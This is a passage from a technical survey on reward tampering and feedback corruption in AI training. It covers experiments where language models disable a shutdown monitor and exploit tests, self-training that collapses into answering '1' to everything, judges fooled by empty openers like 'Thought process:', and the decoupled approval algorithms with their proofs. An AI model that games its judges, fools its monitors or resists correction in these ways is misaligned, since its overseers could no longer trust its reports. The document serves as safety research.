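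*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) tries to keep both long-term planning and openness to correction. Making an agent short-sighted isn't enough if each action's immediate score is its estimated long-term value, because blocking a correction may raise that value. Hudson therefore lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, so that it gains nothing from harder ways of preventing one. The method then scores each action as if the agent would refuse, and adds a small bonus for accepting. In the rocks example, the short route past the user would score 9 plus the bonus, so the agent would take it and accept the correction.

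Hudson also tried this on three language models, using only instructions. The coding tasks could be passed only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would shut a model down if it detected signs of this in the model's reasoning. When the models were told simply to pass the tests, and that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the instructions described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%. The models still exploited the tests about 92% of the time, so the change made them accept shutdown but didn't make them more honest at the task. Hudson hasn't yet tested whether training a language model on the transformed goal would have the same effect.

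All these designs rely on a reward function that developers can store and run again. A person's preferences are harder to hold fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences can change. It finds that each definition either tends to allow unwanted influence or is too cautious.

### A timeline of frozen copies

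The same reasoning applies when a frozen copy of a model grades the model's answers and developers replace the copy every $C$ steps. Suppose $C$ is 1,000 and the model can answer either plainly or in a slanted style that lowers its average score by 2 points. If it uses the slanted style throughout an interval, the next copy will grade leniently, adding 5 points to any answer.

| Steps | Copy that grades | Always plain | Always slanted |
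|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | Saved at step 0 | 80 | 78 |
| 1,001–2,000 | Saved at step 1,000 | 80 | 83 |
| 2,001–3,000 | Saved at step 2,000 | 80 | 83 |

A learner that is myopic within each interval gains nothing by slanting its answers, because even with a lenient copy already in place, plain answers would score 85 and slanted ones 83. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with the previous interval as the previous move.

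A learner rewarded across intervals gives up 2 points now for 5 points later. The slanted style gives a higher return if a point in the next interval counts for more than 0.4 of a point now. Making $C$ larger delays the gain but doesn't remove it.

Developers can't tell which kind of learner they have just by calling each interval an "episode". *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes the unit that developers call an episode from the span of time over which training rewards the model for optimising. The two can differ, as they did for some of the Q-learning agents.

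A planner that scored all its future answers with the present copy would gain nothing from a lenient next copy, because it would expect 78 for slanted answers and 80 for plain ones in every interval. Suppose the present copy rewards a habit of underestimating maintenance costs, and the developers intend the next copy to correct that habit. A planner that foresees the correction has a reason to prevent it, for example by hiding the habit from the people who prepare the next copy. A planner that ignores future copies has no such reason, but it also wouldn't try to stop a change that accidentally made the next copy worse.

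Developers can restore the incentive through selection, even if every learner is myopic. Suppose they train several models and keep the checkpoint with the best score at step 3,000. A slanted model with 83 points would then beat a plain one with 80. This can happen without any model planning it, if one picks up the slanted style by chance and keeps it long enough to affect its next copy.

*Scheming AIs* predicts that this kind of outer selection will be much weaker than gradient descent, especially when it consists of researchers trying methods and keeping what works. The unit tests partly support this, since failures were most common with large populations and frequent selection. But the news recommenders changed their audiences more under an outer loop that only copied the best of 20, so selection among a modest number of checkpoints could matter too.

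Developers could reduce the problem by grading all the final checkpoints with the same copy. The plain model would win by 80 to 78 if that copy came from step 0. They could also swap copies between training runs, as Krueger and colleagues swapped environments, so that a strict copy graded the slanted model and the lenient copy graded its rival. But the copy from step 0 has the usual drawbacks of an old copy, and a copy from another run may misjudge skills that its own run didn't teach.

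## Language models that label or judge their own training data

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on labels or grades from a current, frozen or averaged copy of the same model. Most of these groups use maths problems with known answers. They hide the answers during training and check the model's work against them afterwards, so they can tell whether a rising reward comes from better maths.

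### Rewarding the majority answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a model whose only reward was agreement with its own most common answer. Each training step works like this:

1. Take 16 maths problems and have the current model solve each one 32 times.
2. Read off the final answer of each solution and make the most common one the label for that problem.
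3. Give a solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Update the model so that solutions with above-average rewards become more likely, then move on to new problems.

One problem in the paper is to count the positive perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5. Suppose 20 of the 32 solutions give the right answer, 8. Each of these scores 1, while the other 31 solutions average 19/31, or 0.61, so the update reinforces it with a weight of 0.39. Each of the 12 wrong solutions scores 0, while the other 31 average 20/31, or 0.65, so the update discourages it with a weight of 0.65.

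Training on the majority vote among a model's own solutions can teach it something because the vote is often more accurate than a single attempt. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, a vote among 32 solutions is right about 87% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right only about 13% of the time, and training makes the model give the wrong answer more often.

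Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that had already had extra training in maths, separately on three sets of problems. In all three cases, its peak accuracy on recent competition problems was about double the starting model's. With two of the training sets, the peak matched that of training on the true answers. With the hardest set, DAPO, accuracy reached about 75% of what training on the true answers eventually achieved, then fell.

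### From agreement to collapse

Accuracy on DAPO peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps. The reward then jumped while accuracy on other problems collapsed. After 1,200 steps the model answered every problem with a 1 surrounded by random text. Its whole reply to the question about perfect squares was the word "espionage" and a boxed 1. One pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps at 16 problems per step, so the decline began before the model had seen any problem twice.

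The average reward on a problem is the share of solutions that give the most common answer. A model that is right 60% of the time and scatters its wrong answers gets an average reward of 0.6. A model that solves every problem gets a reward of 1, but so does a model that answers "1" to every problem. In the terms of the forecasting examples, both are fixed points with a perfect score, and the second is much easier to reach on hard problems.

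The update treats the labels as constants, and each solution casts only one of the 32 votes on its own label. Most of the model's influence on the labels therefore comes through the weight path. Suppose the answer 1 happens to win the vote on a few hard problems. Training makes the model more likely to answer 1 on those problems and, because it uses the same weights for every problem, probably on others too. The answer 1 then wins the vote on more problems in later batches, and training on those labels makes it more likely still.

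The model may still be able to do the maths. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows a solution from another majority-vote run in which the model correctly worked out that a sum was 142 but gave 0 as its final answer.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid the collapse for a while, all of which limit how far training goes but still reward agreement. When they kept only the easiest third of DAPO, three passes through the problems caused no collapse. The reward quickly settled at around 0.9, which left little to learn from. When they trained on just the 30 problems of one competition, the model became unanimous on nearly every problem and then stopped changing, with its accuracy still high. When all 32 solutions to a problem agree, each earns the average reward, so the update is zero. Developers can also stop training at the peak, which they can identify using true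 answers to as little as 1% of the problems.

### Labels from a frozen or averaged copy

In another experiment, Shafayat and colleagues fixed the labels before training, using the starting model's most common answer to each problem. Training was much more stable than when the current model generated the labels, and performance was comparable. They concluded that updating the labels during training may bring little benefit and can itself cause instability.

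Stored labels remove the incentive to give the same answer to every problem. If 2% of the labels happen to be 1, a model that always answers 1 gets an average reward of 0.02, whereas it would get 1 under live voting. But stored labels also preserve the starting model's mistakes. If its votes were right on 70% of the problems, a model that solved every problem would get an average reward of 0.7, while one that reproduced every label, including the wrong ones, would get 1.

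Zhang and colleagues wanted labels that improve during training without following the model too closely. Their teacher is a Polyak average of the model in training, like the averaged helper in amplification, and the majority answer among eight of its solutions becomes the label. They compared it with a teacher that never changed. These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems:

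| Source of labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Votes of the current model | 78.6 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 11.3 |
| Votes of a frozen copy | 78.0 | 88.4 | 51.7 | 15.9 |
| Votes of an averaged copy | 80.6 | 94.0 | 54.4 | 16.4 |
| True answers | 86.6 | 87.2 | 61.8 | 24.6 |

Labels from the averaged copy beat those from the frozen copy on all four tests, by 0.4 to 5.6 points. True answers did much better than both except on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where they did worst of the four label sources. GSM8K is therefore a poor measure of label quality here. The table doesn't contradict Shafayat and colleagues, since frozen labels and current votes scored about the same.

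Label accuracy shows the difference more directly. The frozen copy's labels stayed at about the same accuracy throughout training, while the averaged copy's steadily improved. The current model's labels improved briefly and then fell to almost zero accuracy, so its scores in the table are presumably from before that drop.

It isn't clear that averaging would stay stable in a much longer run. At each step, the teacher moved about 1% of the way toward the current weights at first, but only about 0.01% by the end. On that schedule, the weights from the last 100 steps of a 300-step run make up less than 10% of the final teacher. A fault that appeared late in training would have little effect on the labels, so the experiment was a weak test of what happens when a fault does affect them.

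Rewording the question was a less reliable way to produce labels than using older weights. Zhang and colleagues also had the current model answer a reworded version of each problem, and used its majority answer as the label for the original. Training stayed stable on one set of problems but collapsed on another, DAPO, because a model can give the same wrong answer to both wordings.

### When votes are good enough

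Training on majority-vote labels can be nearly as good as training on true answers, even though the labels are often wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that each training step adds up the updates from many problems and applies the total to weights that all of them share. At typical batch sizes, a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so a wrong label has very little effect by itself.

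The effect of the errors depends on whether they point in the same direction. If their directions are unrelated, their sum grows only with the square root of their number, while the part that correct updates have in common grows in proportion to the number of problems. Making the batch 100 times larger then makes the sum of the errors about 10 times larger and the common part 100 times larger.

Wilson and colleagues compared updates from votes with updates from true answers on five models. Once they corrected for sampling noise, the two pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. In one batch, 76 problems had wrong labels, and they estimate that the combined update still made correct solutions more likely on 82% of them. In a separate test, they flipped some of the true labels. Flipping up to 30% at random didn't change the direction of the update, but flipping the same share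 by a single rule, which marked the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, ruined it.

Always answering 1 is an extreme case of an error shared by many problems. That may be why voting can track the true answers for hundreds of steps and then fail badly. The most harmful mistakes in a frozen copy's labels are likewise misconceptions that affect a whole class of problems. Slips on single problems mostly cancel out, but these misconceptions don't, and the stored labels repeat them on every pass.

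Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, had much less success with the current model's votes. Only models specialised in maths improved. On science questions, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B made temporary gains, then collapsed to a single output after 500 steps. Llama models failed too. However, a small Llama base model did learn from votes if the researchers first fine-tuned it on worked reasoning, and it did better still with extra maths pretraining before the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on final solutions to the same problems, without the reasoning, wasn't enough.

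Both studies included Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Wilson and colleagues found that its first update from votes pointed in the right direction, while Rahman and colleagues found that the model didn't benefit from a full training run. These results are compatible, because a good first update doesn't guarantee good ones later. Wilson and colleagues followed only a Qwen model through training. The updates agreed at every checkpoint they examined, but the run with true answers still ended ahead.

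### Judges that read the answer

A model in training can influence a judge's grade through the solution it writes, even if the judge's weights never change, because the judge reads the solution before grading it. A stored label is fixed before the model writes its solution, so the solution can't affect it.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the problem when one of their training runs went wrong. The judge was a separate, fixed model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the response matched it. The model in training began writing fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) per response. It wrote an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" and then stopped, and the judge kept marking these responses as correct.

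Zhao and colleagues then gave such empty responses to a range of judges. On one set of general questions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted a single blank space about 50% of the time and "Thought process:" 67% of the time. The rate for "Thought process:" was 73% for Llama 3 70B, 29% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for Claude 4. To reduce these errors, they took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled these fragments as wrong. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples accepted none of the empty responses on the same questions. But this retraining only removes a weakness that the developers already know about.

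A weakness in a frozen judge has no effect on training until the model produces a response that exploits it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) shows that the first trick a model learns to exploit tends to be the one that earns the most rewards at the start of training. The number of rewards depends on how often the model already produces the trick and how often the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 2% of responses and is accepted 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step, while one that appears in 0.2% and is accepted 90% of the time earns about one every two steps.

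The model exploited a trick in 12 of 36 runs with fixed judges, and in all 12 the first trick it exploited was the one with the highest expected number of rewards. It exploited tricks only on hard problems, where a trick is often the only response that earns a reward. The researchers had to plant the tricks in the model beforehand because it almost never produced them naturally. Newer judges may also accept fewer tricks, since one from 2026 accepted essentially only one of the 14 tested.

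#### When the judge changes too

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), the judge was usually the current model. After solving a problem, the model was shown its solution and asked "Is the answer correct?", and its reward rose with the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy on grade-school problems climbed from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as in training with the true answers.

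Much later in training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had filled up with repetitions of the final answer and empty claims that it was the only logical conclusion. Adding three frozen judges from other model families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found phrases that earned high scores from most of the judges.

Rentschler and Roberts also compared the current model with a frozen copy as judge in shorter runs, and found little difference. With two frozen judges from other model families, accuracy peaked and then declined, so a fixed judge doesn't always prevent a decline. The long run used the current model as judge, so it doesn't show whether a frozen copy would have lasted longer.

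Correct answers helped much more. When the researchers showed the judge the correct answer on 10% of the training problems, accuracy remained stable throughout the long run. With only 1%, it fell slightly. In both cases, the judge still changed along with the model. Rentschler and Roberts think that a few checkable problems are enough to keep the judge's standard of correctness from drifting and to stop tricks from earning consistent rewards.

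### Solving the problem before seeing the answer

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) separates changes in the judge from changes in the answers. During training, the model judged its own answers without a reference solution and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted over the ones it had rejected, so the judge changed along with the model. Zhou measured the effect with a frozen copy of the original judge. On a set of 128 problems, the share of wrong answers that this copy accepted rose from 65% to 89% after training. Because the copy's weights hadn't changed, the rise came entirely from the answers becoming more convincing.

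Over the full test set, the judge's overall pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose by making the model answer without working through the problem first. This makes the effect much larger. If 20% of answers are right and a judge accepts 97% of these and 91% of the wrong ones, it accepts

$$0.20 \times 0.97 + 0.80 \times 0.91 \approx 0.92$$

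of all answers, a gap of 72 percentage points. The gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers. When Zhou let the model reason, its accuracy was above 80% and the gap was only about 9 points.

Replacing the judge didn't solve the problem. Zhou had other fixed models grade the same answers, and they accepted more of the wrong ones after training too. The only method in this table that held up was to have the judge solve the problem without seeing the answer, and accept the answer only if it matched:

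| How a fixed judge graded | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B reads the answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B reads the answer | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B reads the answer | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B solves the problem blind | 1.2% | 1.0% |

The answer doesn't have to be hidden from the judge if the judge must write down its own answer before comparing the two. With that requirement, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it could see the answer and was only told to recompute the solution. The same small model could solve 93% of these problems, but it tended not to use that ability when it could already see an answer.

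Zhou then used blind solving as the training reward. With the rest of the training loop unchanged, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three repetitions. The new reward prevented deception but barely changed the model's accuracy. In a similar experiment with a Gemma model, a separate Qwen model solved the problems blind and accepted about 0.5% of wrong answers.

#### Where blind solving stops working

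Blind solving needs a judge that can solve the problem. If the judge is right on 93% of the problems where the candidate's answer is wrong, it accepts at most 7% of those wrong answers, and it reaches 7% only if every one of its own mistakes matches the candidate's. A weak judge makes too many mistakes for this limit to help. In coding tasks, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs. Requiring the judge to commit to its own solution first shrank the gap between its pass rate and the true pass rate from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but widened it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

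The method also requires a task with a definite answer. A judge can solve a sum without seeing the model's answer and then compare the two numbers, but two good plans for a transit system may have little in common. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a list of criteria or a set of tests before it reads the answer, but leaves this for future work.

If the blind solver is the current model, its solution is a label from the current weights, much like a majority vote with one voter. A model that answered 1 to every question would then always pass its own blind check. This problem had little chance to appear in Zhou's training, because it lasted only two rounds and the judge, unlike the model in training, could reason at length. Using a frozen copy as the blind solver would avoid the problem.

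### What a frozen copy shares with its successor

A frozen copy doesn't provide independent evidence, because the current model started from the same weights and probably has many of the same misconceptions. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence. Even models from different families have overlapping weaknesses. In Zhou's experiment, judges from three families all accepted the same 581 wrong answers, when about 497 would be expected if their mistakes were independent. A model and its frozen copy presumably share more weaknesses than models from different families do.

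Some traits can pass from one model to another without being visible in the training data, an effect known as *subliminal learning*. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal, although the numbers contained no references to cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also demonstrated it in the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

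*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. If that is right, the effect may not appear when developers update all of a model's weights. The effect is probably less of a concern for stored majority votes than for self-distillation, because a vote supplies one short answer per problem, while a distilled student imitates everything its teacher writes. But where the effect does occur, developers can't stop it by reading a frozen copy's output and removing anything suspicious.

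### Which routes remain open

None of these methods differentiates through the label or grade, so all of them close the gradient path. Stored labels also close the output path, because nobody has to read a solution to grade it, and they close the weight path until someone replaces them. A frozen judge closes the weight path, but the output path stays open if the judge reads solutions. Blind solving closes the output path but leaves the weight path open if the solver is the current model.

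The action path hardly arises when a model can only write solutions to maths problems. But an agent that can access the files on its training machine might be able to edit stored labels, however carefully its developers produced them.

The selection path depends on how developers choose which checkpoint to keep. If they test each one on a few problems with known correct answers, they will notice a collapse and keep an earlier version, but if they choose by how often a model's answers agree with each other, they will keep the version that answers 1 to everything.

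## How decoupled approval works and what it guarantees

Even with stored labels and frozen judges, an agent may be able to change the feedback through its actions. Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues introduced in 2020, addresses this problem. The agent can still tamper with the feedback, but the overseer scores a *query action*, which the agent draws separately from the *executed action* it carries out. The method builds on Christiano's proposal to train agents on approval instead of outcomes, and on work by Everitt's group on learning the value of a situation from outside it.

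### Acting on predicted approval

Christiano made this proposal in a 2014 essay, which the explanatory website Arbital hosts as *Approval directed agents*. An agent called Arthur estimates how highly an overseer called Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Because Hugh rarely has to rate actions himself, Arthur can estimate the ratings Hugh would give if he had hours for each decision, powerful computers and many assistants. One of those assistants can be an earlier version of Arthur, an idea that Christiano later developed into amplification.

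Hugh's ratings have to account for risk. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is best and 0 to the rest, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives −1,000 for driving onto a collapsing bridge and 0.9 for a needless detour, driving has an expected rating of about −9, so Arthur takes the detour.

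In one version, Arthur learns from examples, and Hugh can enter a rating for any action at any time, including actions Arthur didn't take. Christiano expected that Arthur would "make no effort to manipulate these judgments", because it only predicts ratings and acts on the prediction. But he added that what Arthur does now affects what Hugh does later, and therefore the predicted ratings. If pressing a button would make Hugh rate the press highly, and Arthur predicts this accurately, Arthur presses the button.

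To save the overseer's time, Christiano also suggested in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that people label only a random subset of the learner's decisions, chosen after the learner has made them. The learner can't tell which decisions will be labeled, so it can't behave well only on those. But if the learner executes a decision before someone labels it, that decision may corrupt its own label.

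### Learning about a state from outside it

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, traced this problem to the fact that an agent in ordinary reinforcement learning learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. The robot never gets a reading of the shower's reward from any other state, so nothing contradicts the false one.

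The robot can't work out the true reward by reasoning harder about its readings. If a true reward function has values between 0 and 1, replacing every value $r$ with $1-r$ gives a reversed function, and some pattern of corruption makes that function produce exactly the same readings as the original. The robot therefore can't tell whether the shower's reward is false or the reward for baking cakes is. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues used this symmetry to prove that if every pattern of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case loss of true reward is at least half that of the worst agent.

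Their alternative, *decoupled reinforcement learning*, gives an agent in state $s$ a reading of the reward of another state $s'$, and $s'$ may change each time. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. If at most $q$ states produce corrupt readings, the agent can learn the true reward of $s'$ by observing it either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. With $q = 3$, seven states are enough, because at least four of the seven readings are correct and a majority vote gives the true reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, only one state provides a reading of each reward, so the majority vote is guaranteed to work only when $q = 0$.

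Uesato and colleagues apply the same separation to actions. Their overseer gives feedback on a different action from the one the agent takes, but in the agent's current state, so the feedback stays relevant to situations the agent encounters. A majority vote no longer helps, because the agent might be in a corrupt state every time it asks for feedback. Their guarantees therefore need a different assumption about what tampering does.

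### Approval before execution

The simplest protection is to have a person score each action before the agent carries it out, which Uesato and colleagues call human-in-the-loop approval. The agent describes the action it proposes, and training reinforces proposals that scored well. The person scores a proposal to press the button before the agent presses it, so the press can't raise that score. The press can raise the score of the next proposal, but training credits the extra points to that proposal, whatever it is.

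The drawback is that the agent has to wait while a person judges each action. If the agent acts ten times a second and each judgment takes 30 seconds, one hour of activity requires 300 hours of judging. The person could also refuse actions with low scores, but training doesn't depend on this, because the protection comes from scoring each action before the agent takes it.

Decoupled approval has a similar effect, but it relies on random sampling instead of the order of events. In each state, the agent independently draws two actions from its policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to actions. It executes one and asks a person to score the other. The agent still sometimes asks about the button, but it is no more likely to do so when it presses the button than at other times. The extra points therefore go to good and bad queries alike. The agent also doesn't have to wait for the person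 to score its queries. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues described the method as closely related to approval direction and the counterfactual oracle. The oracle also separates the outputs that affect the world from those that provide training data.

### The corrupt-feedback decision process

To prove anything about tampering, researchers need a model in which it can happen. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward that always reaches the agent intact. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, extended it to a *corrupt-feedback* version. Each step runs as follows:

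1. In state $S_t$, the agent executes an action $A_t$ and submits a query $K_t$.
2. The overseer's true feedback on the query is $D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$.
3. The executed action leads to a new state $S_{t+1}$.
4. The agent receives a possibly altered version of that feedback, $\tilde D_{t+1}$. A corruption function $c$ computes it from the new state, the query and the true feedback.

Because $c$ depends on the state after the action, an action can corrupt feedback that arrives in the same step. The model also contains a true reward function, which defines the intended task and which researchers use to evaluate the agent. The agent's designer chooses a separate feedback function $\delta$, which could return a satisfaction rating, a demonstration or an approval score.

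For a personal assistant, the state includes the user's mood and beliefs. The true reward reflects the preferences the user had before any manipulation, and corruption is the difference between those preferences and the ones the user reports. An assistant that gets its user hooked on simple games might receive excellent feedback but little true reward.

In decoupled approval, every query is an action, and $\delta(s,k)$ is higher for actions that the overseer prefers in state $s$, taking their long-term consequences into account. The guarantees assume that the overseer knows the environment well enough to judge this correctly. They also assume that tampering adds the same offset to the score of every query:

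$$c(s', k, d) = d + c_{s'}.$$

The offset $c_{s'}$ can be any size and can depend on the agent's last action, because that action determines the new state $s'$, but it can't depend on $k$. A button that adds 10 points to every score satisfies this assumption, but one that replaces every score with 100 doesn't, and while it is pressed the scores contain no information about which action the overseer prefers.

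### Policy gradients with a separate query

Uesato and colleagues give two algorithms. The first modifies a policy gradient, which makes actions with good scores more likely. Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives to action $a$ in state $s$. After setting the initial weights, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Observe the current state $s$.
2. Draw an action $a$ and a query $k$ independently from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)$.
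3. Execute $a$, which leads to $s'$, and receive the possibly corrupted score $\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$.
4. Update the weights by $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$.

The gradient in the last step, called the *score function*, is the direction to move the weights to make $k$ more likely. The executed action appears in that step only through the offset. Setting $k = a$ in the second step would turn the procedure back into an ordinary policy gradient trained on approval.

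Proposition 7 in the paper states that the average update is the same as it would be without any tampering. Substituting the score into the update gives an average of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[c_{s'}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary update for honest approval. In the second, $c_{s'}$ depends on $a$ but not on $k$, and the agent drew the two independently, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

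$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

The average score function is always zero, because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1 whatever the weights are:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(k \mid s)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The offset therefore disappears from the average update. If $k$ were the executed action, $c_{s'}$ would depend on $k$ and the average of the product wouldn't factor, so the offset would remain and the update would favour whichever action produces it.

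#### Two actions and an offset of 10

A two-action example in the paper's appendix illustrates the difference numerically. The overseer's approval is 1 for the good action and 0 for tampering, but executing the tampering action adds 10 to the score. With ordinary coupled feedback, the agent receives 1 for the good action and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper.

With decoupled feedback, a query about the good action scores $1 + 10p$ on average and a query about tampering scores $10p$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent executes the tampering action. The good action leads by 1 whatever $p$ is and however much tampering adds to the feedback.

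Single updates can still go the wrong way. Suppose the policy is a single number, the log-odds of the good action, and $p = 0.5$. The four combinations of query and executed action are then equally likely:

| Query | Executed action | Score | Push towards the good action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 | +0.5 |
| Good | Tampering | 11 | +5.5 |
| Tampering | Good | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 | −5 |

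When both draws are the tampering action, the update strongly reinforces tampering. The second row outweighs this because it gives the same 10 points to the good action. The average push is +0.25, the same as with honest approval. Coupled feedback allows only the first and last rows, which average −2.25.

The guarantee applies to the average push, but corruption still adds noise. With these numbers and the policy held at even odds, the average push takes about 900 queries to reach two standard errors above zero. If tampering added 1,000 points instead of 10, the average push would be the same, but reaching that threshold would take about 8 million queries. A large enough offset could make learning impractically slow without ever making tampering the better-scoring query.

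### Update incentives and convergence incentives

Uesato and colleagues distinguish two senses in which an algorithm can give an agent an incentive. *Update incentives* concern the direction of each training step, and they are aligned if moving the weights by the average update never lowers the policy's expected approval in any state. *Convergence incentives* concern where training ends, and they are aligned if the policy converges with probability one to a policy that chooses the actions the overseer most approves of.

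Neither kind guarantees the other. In the two-action case the average push is $p(1-p)$, so an agent that begins by tampering 99.9% of the time gets an average push of only about 0.001. Every average update is in the right direction, but a training run of ordinary length could end before the agent has changed much. Conversely, an algorithm could reach a good final policy only after a long period of tampering, which could do lasting damage.

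For the policy gradient, Proposition 7 alone isn't enough to prove aligned update incentives, since a step in the right direction can still overshoot. The researchers prove these incentives for policies that mix two fixed strategies in an adjustable proportion. Expected approval then rises steadily as the better strategy gets more weight, so a step of any length towards it helps. They prove convergence only when expected approval is a concave function of the policy's parameters, which means any local maximum is also a global one. Neural networks don't generally satisfy that condition.

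### Q-learning with a separate query

The second algorithm keeps a table of values $Q(s,k)$, which estimate the approval of each action in each state. After a query it updates only the entry for that query:

$$Q(s,k) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,k) + \alpha\,\tilde d.$$

Unlike the deep Q-network's target, $\tilde d$ contains no estimate of the next state's value. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest value and sometimes explores at random. It makes the two draws independently here too, but this isn't enough to prevent tampering because the policy changes during training.

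To see why, suppose the agent in the two-action case tampers with probability 0.9 for a while, then 0.1 for an equally long period, and draws its queries with the same probabilities.

| | Average score, good query | Average score, tampering query |
|---|---|---|
| Period with $p = 0.9$ | 10 | 9 |
| Period with $p = 0.1$ | 2 | 1 |
| All queries together | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Both periods weighted equally | 6 | 5 |

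The good action scores 1 higher than tampering in each period but far lower over all queries combined, because most queries about tampering come from the period when the agent was tampering and every score was high. This is an example of *confounding*. The policy at the time influences both the query and the executed action, so the two are correlated over training as a whole even though they are independent at each step. In the researchers' simulations of the two-action case, the agent usually ended up tampering when the confounding was not corrected.

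The remedy is an *importance sampling* correction, which makes the step size inversely proportional to the probability of the query:

$$\alpha = \frac{\alpha_{\text{init}}}{M_t(s)\,\pi_K(k \mid s)}.$$

Here $\pi_K$ is the policy that draws the queries, $\alpha_{\text{init}}$ is a constant and $M_t(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ so far. Less likely queries get larger updates, so every action has the same expected step size on any given visit, as in the last row of the table. The policy gradient doesn't need this correction because its score function already divides by the probability of the query.

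Dividing by a very small query probability would make some update steps very large, so the query policy never stops exploring. With four actions and $\alpha_{\text{init}} = 0.01$, at least 4% of queries are random, so each action has at least a 1% chance of being queried. The policy that chooses which actions to execute explores less as visits accumulate, so an agent can keep querying a harmful action long after it has almost stopped taking it.

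Proposition 9 describes the average update. For each query, the expected change in its value is

$$h_1\big(\delta(s,k) - Q_t(s,k)\big) + h_2,$$

where $h_1$ is positive and both $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the same for every query. Tampering affects only $h_2$, which cancels when we compare two actions. If the overseer prefers $k_1$ to $k_2$, then either $k_1$ already has the higher value or the average update raises it relative to $k_2$. This is the Q-learning counterpart of an aligned update incentive.

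Proposition 10 concerns the end of training. For any two actions, the difference between their values converges with probability one to the difference in the overseer's approval:

$$Q_t(s,k) - Q_t(s,k') \;\to\; \delta(s,k) - \delta(s,k').$$

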